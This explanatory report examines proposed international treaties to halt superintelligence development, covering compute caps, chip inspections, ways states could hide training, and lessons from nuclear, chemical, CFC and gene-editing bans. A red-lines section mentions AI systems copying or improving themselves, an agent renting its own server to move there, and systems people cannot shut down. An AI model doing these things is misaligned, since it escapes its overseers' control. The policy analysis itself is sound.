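5. Harmless civilian uses can continue without giving cover to forbidden ones.

Nuclear weapons come fairly close to meeting all five. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, and inspectors can weigh the material at a power station to check whether any is missing. AI meets some of the conditions much better than others.

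### The MIRI draft

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 treaty articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

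| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

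The ban would apply to training runs above a set amount of computing power, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Meta used 38 times that amount to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Companies could keep running models they had already trained.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, then would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

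The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research the draft bans outright. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computing power would fail without such restrictions. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, according to an estimate in the draft's commentary.

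A government that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own executive council votes to stop it.

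Penalties would start with extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data centre used to develop superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed the treaty, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

### A simpler draft and a temporary one

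*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), an earlier draft with the same limit but far less institutional detail, proposed a ban on models above 10²⁴ FLOP and safety rules from 10²¹. The ban would have covered possessing and using the larger models as well as developing them, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Governments would have reported their own large stocks of chips and reviewed the limit every year, but the draft left creating an inspection agency to later negotiations. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, the group behind the British superintelligence bill.

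In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how such a treaty would end. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances a member could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. That would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

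An easy exit makes a treaty more attractive to join but gives the remaining members less warning. Finke's proposal would not require a departing country to give up its chips. At the speeds MIRI's team assumes, a country with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit 28 hours after leaving.

### How inspectors would check

Checks on compliance would start with chip manufacturing. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Sales records from a few companies would therefore show where most chips went. Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's team suggests the same arrangement for AI. China's own chip industry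 would need separate monitoring.

Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts. Sixteen of them draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home car charger, so inspectors would have to find small clusters through sales records, informants and visits.

| H100s in the cluster | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's target for finding it | Use of satellites |
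|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

After inspectors find the chips, they still have to learn what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and make owners declare each job, then rerun some of the jobs to see whether the results match. Because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, inspectors could also require slow cables, which would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model.

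Chips that report their own activity would reduce the need for inspectors to visit. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat it, and a year later they had seen little progress. Until such chips are available, the draft would require either inspectors on site or chips that stay switched off.

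### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections of things they care about a great deal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest inspection system had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors did fail. In Iraq, for example, inspectors checked only the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was in buildings next to those sites.

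Some solutions from arms control would transfer to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, information at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker estimates, very roughly, that inspecting data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections.

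The comparison depends on engineers developing an affordable way to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. Nuclear inspections expanded this way after starting with research reactors. Baker applies the conclusion only to training that requires thousands of specialised chips, because algorithms and data are harder to track.

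Nuclear inspections are also slow. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency had not finished checking for undeclared material in 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest agreements. Some delay is acceptable for nuclear inspections because a bomb programme usually takes years, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model past MIRI's limit in little more than a day. A model just over the limit would not be a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much more training would produce one, so it is impossible to say how much warning inspectors would need.

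### Efficiency, copies and hidden clusters

Better training methods would weaken a treaty's compute limit, just as they weaken the thresholds in national laws. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for the five years of Finke's agreement, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency instead doubled every 16 months, it could match one that takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

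MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and the draft's commentary concedes that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI unnoticed.

MIRI's draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Leading laboratories now use AI for a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed today would probably need to include checks on what finished models are used for. MIRI's team had hoped to avoid such checks because they require more invasive inspections.

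By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The draft allows for continued use of these models and is meant only to prevent large improvements to them. This leaves a gap, because a cluster of exactly 16 H100s need not be registered, yet at the draft's assumed speed it would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about 73 days.

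A cheat could also split a training run between sites. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of MIRI's limit. The draft treaty treats machines that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together.

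The concentrated chip supply is the best answer to these worries. A secret project could improve its methods, but it would struggle to build its own version of TSMC to replace ageing chips. But monitoring production does nothing about chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips, each able to reach the limit in four months.

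Armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. The draft would allow more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Missiles can be inspected under a soft cover because inspectors only need to count what is underneath, but checking a training run can mean reading the code and data. Without the private method of checking chips that Baker calls for, a military data centre would be the obvious place to cheat.

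### Whether governments would rather stop

A government may prefer a halt by everyone to a race, but prefer even more to be the only one that continues. Suppose it values winning alone at 100, a halt by everyone at 50 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If winning is safe, it has a reason to cheat. If continuing alone carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the halt is better. With these invented values, the halt becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 4.5%.

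Many disagreements about a treaty are therefore disagreements about the risk. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that this should justify a halt. They also concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 suggests that he still puts winning the AI race first.

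Sceptics fear that a country could cheat on a treaty and get ahead of those that complied. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an agreement would be unstable because one country could too easily break away and race ahead. MIRI's team replies that neither government would have to rely on trust, because both would keep their spies and satellites, receive everything the treaty's inspectors found, and offer asylum to informants. This is a good answer for a project that employs hundreds of people, but it is less convincing for a small, loyal team, which the veto over challenge inspections would help a government protect.

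Other critics worry about the power a treaty would create. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement without the other members' consent, and they would judge whether an attack on a third country had been justified. Governments would also monitor researchers and suppress some publications. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is close and that someone could control it, so anyone who doubts either has less reason to accept the surveillance.

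### Calls for red lines

Some scientists would start with a short list of forbidden abilities. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included bans on self-replication and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

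A ban on self-replication would need careful wording. It should presumably stop an agent from renting its own server and moving there, but still allow a company's software to start 500 more copies of a customer service agent when demand rises, even though no employee approves each one. A rule that people must always be able to shut a system down would also need careful wording, probably including an exception for downloaded copies, as in California's SB 1047.

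Red lines would be harder to verify than a compute limit. An inspector can count chips without access to a model, but to learn whether a model can copy itself, someone has to test it with its owner's permission.

### What governments have signed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed. The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and does not appear to be in force yet.

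The convention sets no limit on computing power or capability and provides for no inspections. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. A secret military project to build superintelligence could therefore fall outside it altogether. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in some other way. The convention requires governments to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them.

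The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two countries the MIRI draft depends on.

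### The US–China talks of 2026

After Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the US and Chinese governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

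The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name reflects an agreement at the same summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the term covers every chatbot, it may be unclear what a promise to control "super intelligence" covers.

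Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

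Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to their treaty in six stages. Stage two includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials, yearly confidential reports on powerful AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel fits that stage, but neither government has publicly promised the reports or the notice. Limits on training come in stage three. The new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

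## How well treaties and bans have held technologies back

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the research on treaties of every kind and concluded that most had failed to produce their intended effects. Their finding matters for AI because the case for an AI treaty modelled on arms control depends on such treaties changing what governments do.

### The review of 224 studies

Mathieu Poirier and his fellow researchers searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to pool, according to Nautilus' interview with Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties.

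The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). This puts all the studies on one scale but doesn't show how large each effect was. Suppose one treaty cut a pollutant by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another cut one by 20% with a standard error of 10 points. The first scores 4 and the second 2, although the second treaty probably did far more.

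*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but that those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The paper acknowledges that some of these treaties may have failed, while others have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit. A few were associated with worse outcomes, such as increases in child labour under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. This may be because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

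Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. But Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding rests on those two environmental treaties, so the review can't show whether enforcement helps a weapons treaty.

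The review offers little evidence about weapons or technology in general. Its six subject areas included security but not technology, and it left out treaties between only two countries, such as the SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles. The project began as a study of health, which may partly explain the gap. One strength of the review is that its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparisons by subject and by enforcement in advance, so the researchers did not pick them after seeing the results.

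Economists dispute even the success of trade treaties. The review ranked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade among the best performers, partly for its effects on child labour and migration. Hicks's *Big Treaties, Small Effects* cites studies finding that the agreement's tariff cuts did not increase total trade between its members.

Later work finds more favourable results for treaties on peace and security. *Peace Rules!* (Eslava, Esteves and Rohner, 2025) uses data from 1850 to 2014 to study worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affected some countries more than others for reasons unconnected with their own disputes. The surges made wars between small countries and greater powers less likely. This is evidence about treaties in general and does not show that any particular weapons ban worked.

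### Governments choose what they sign

Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better. Countries in a small group may hold each other to account, or they may have already agreed before negotiating. The second possibility complicates nearly all research on treaties, because a government can sign a treaty that only requires what it already planned to do.

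A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that the treaties required little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She compares its concerts with those in a district that has not cut rehearsals, finds that both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments can choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

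Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they describe two countries that each have 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its tariffs in return.

In the paper's example, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same logic, good compliance with shallow arms treaties is weak evidence that governments would comply with deep ones, such as the proposed halts to AI training.

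Other political scientists, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, think most violations come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff, and that help and transparency fix them better than punishment does. Downs and colleagues don't deny that this describes existing treaties, but they doubt it would hold for more demanding ones.

Researchers have tried to remove the effect of self-selection statistically. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this to judging a drug when patients have decided for themselves whether to take it. Its example is a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar current transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had made the promise restricted these payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not. But the share of future signatories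 with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed.

An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries and put the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points. Von Stein also controlled for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to sound policy, and concluded that signing itself had little effect.

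Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein's method still showed a 13-point effect, and that much of the gap between the two estimates came from unrelated statistical choices. When they matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, the effect was again close to the original 27 points. They also argued that a treaty can attract mainly countries already willing to comply and still constrain them later, when breaking the promise becomes tempting. A government that lifts its restrictions to sign has arguably responded to the treaty before joining it.

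That exchange was about a public economic policy with more than 3,000 yearly observations. Studies of weapons treaties have far fewer cases, and governments hide the behaviour that researchers need to count.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits all its other members never to acquire them. Those members must open their nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine.

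India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But several members tried, including Iraq and Libya.

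The gap between Kennedy's figure and nine does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was describing a fear and other things also restrained countries. The United States promised to defend many countries that could have built a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

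Self-selection also appears in nuclear treaties. Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* studied the 109 states that could join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States involved in military conflicts, or with the resources for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify, although their membership would matter most.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) made the most careful attempt to account for this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members.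 They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% a year for members and 6.65% for non-members. At those rates, about 11% of members and half of non-members would start a programme within a decade.

A government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has strong reason to look like one that doesn't, and matching similar countries can't correct for ambitions that don't show up in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did reduce proliferation, though by how much is uncertain.

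### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme in secret, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff.

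In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

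The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors could not have removed it from the country. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says the international response had minimal consequences for President Assad, and notes that no outside authority can force a state to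 keep an arms control agreement. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. A few months later, a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that inspections were crucial to the nuclear and chemical treaties. It includes challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the chemical convention's first 25 years, so the routine checks on declared stocks probably did more. The paper's conclusion may still be consistent with Hoffman's finding that oversight made no difference, because oversight in a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads governments' own reports.

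Comparing the biological and chemical weapons conventions is the closest thing to a test of whether inspections work. The largest known biological weapons programme ran while the biological convention, which has no inspectors, was in force. Under the chemical convention, which does have inspectors, countries destroyed nearly all their declared stocks. But the chemical convention also came after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles. Chemical weapons are also easier to account for, because an army needs tonnes of them, while a laboratory can regrow a biological weapon from a single vial.

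*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues think governments accept inspectors only when they feel very vulnerable and also trust each other somewhat, a combination that has become rare.

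### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that month, and a Chinese company that had been advertising a portable model reportedly stopped making it within a few years. The ban does not provide for inspections, but there is no sign that blinding lasers have become a normal weapon of war.

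Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They already had other ways to disable soldiers, and the protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. The United States, Russia and China all joined it.

By contrast, many armies still want cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 a group of states gave up on reaching consensus under the same convention and began separate talks, with voting and a two-year deadline. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons, and they recommend the same kind of talks for autonomous weapons.

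### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It now covers nearly 100 such substances. Members have phased out about 99% of them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their CFC production and may not trade CFCs with countries outside it. Taipei Times (2024) credits this trade rule with much of the protocol's success, because each new member shrank the market for countries that stayed out. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes it could sell instead.

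Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

Some of the early progress might have happened even without the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments would have made most of the first cuts under the protocol voluntarily. That argument is less persuasive for the complete phase-out that followed, especially in poorer countries, which received money from other members to pay for it.

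### Human cloning and gene editing

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. There is no worldwide treaty, but the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, after failing to agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human birth.

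Technical difficulty may have done as much as law to hold back human reproductive cloning. When a laboratory in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, even its more successful method took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two live births. Few prospective parents would accept those odds, and other fertility treatments meet most of the same needs.

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is technically easier. A Council of Europe convention has banned it since 1999 in the countries that ratified the convention, and a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from his experiment was born the next year.

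Chinese guidelines already forbade pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, but nobody had checked what He Jiankui was doing. The outside world learned of the experiment from journalists and from He himself after the twins were born. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

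No other births from edited embryos appear to have followed. The punishment and other scientists' outrage probably discouraged imitators. The medical case was also weak, since doctors can already prevent HIV infection and screen embryos for many inherited diseases. In 2025, however, an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

### Technologies that governments gave up

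Treaties explain only some of the cases in which technologies were held back. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned a technology that looked strategically promising. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. By Maas's count, governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them.

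Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons that exist, while cancelled projects leave little or no record. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when officials dropped it because of safety fears, treaty commitments or public pressure.

Many of these technologies were of little use, so the fact that governments abandoned them doesn't show whether they would abandon useful ones. Teller's bomb would have been enormous and destroyed far more than any military target. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's cases, needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles soon did their job better. Maas accepts that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some of the cases.

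Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are harder to dismiss as cases where the technology had little value, because the countries that kept theirs plainly thought the weapons valuable. But Maas's list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it includes only cases of restraint. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the attempts to stop a technology that failed, as the American government's attempt to stop strong encryption eventually did.

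Maas does not conclude that restraining AI would be easy. Projects that governments cancelled often had a single owner, a long and uncertain path to completion, and nothing to sell along the way. AI has many developers, and each improvement can earn money immediately.

### What the successful bans had in common

The ratings below are rough, and some are debatable. "Easy to count" means outsiders can measure the banned thing or what it is made from.

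| Ban | Easy to count | Few producers | Substitute | Military value | Inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly, an ally's protection | High | Yes | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles only | No | Yes | Low for modern armies | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
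| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | Yes | Low | No | No known widespread use |
| Cluster munitions | Partly | No | Partly | High | No | Main military powers stayed out |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Reports and air samples | About 99% phased out |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Only after a birth | No | Mostly | None | No | No known clones, three edited children |

The factors most consistently associated with success are the availability of a substitute and low military value. Inspection does not seem essential, since the laser ban has held without it, but the bans that have held without inspection cover technologies few governments wanted. The NPT is the only case in which most countries gave up something of high military value. It is backed by inspections, the scarcity of a necessary material and pressure from powerful states. It also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons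 keep them, which made it much easier for those countries to support.

Seven cases can't establish a rule about five features. Even if each feature were either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the table covers seven at most. The features also tend to occur together, so nobody can tell whether CFCs disappeared because of the substitutes, the trade rule or the small number of producers. Adding cases would be difficult because there are few to add. Outside nuclear arms control, Baker counts only two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the chemical weapons treaty and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

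The cases are not independent, because the same few powers shaped most of the weapons treaties, often in response to one another. Governments may also attempt a ban only when they expect it to work, which could skew the sample toward successes. The table is therefore more useful for finding a proposal's weak points than for predicting its chance of success. For example, none of the seven cases is a successful ban on something valuable, easy to hide and without a substitute.
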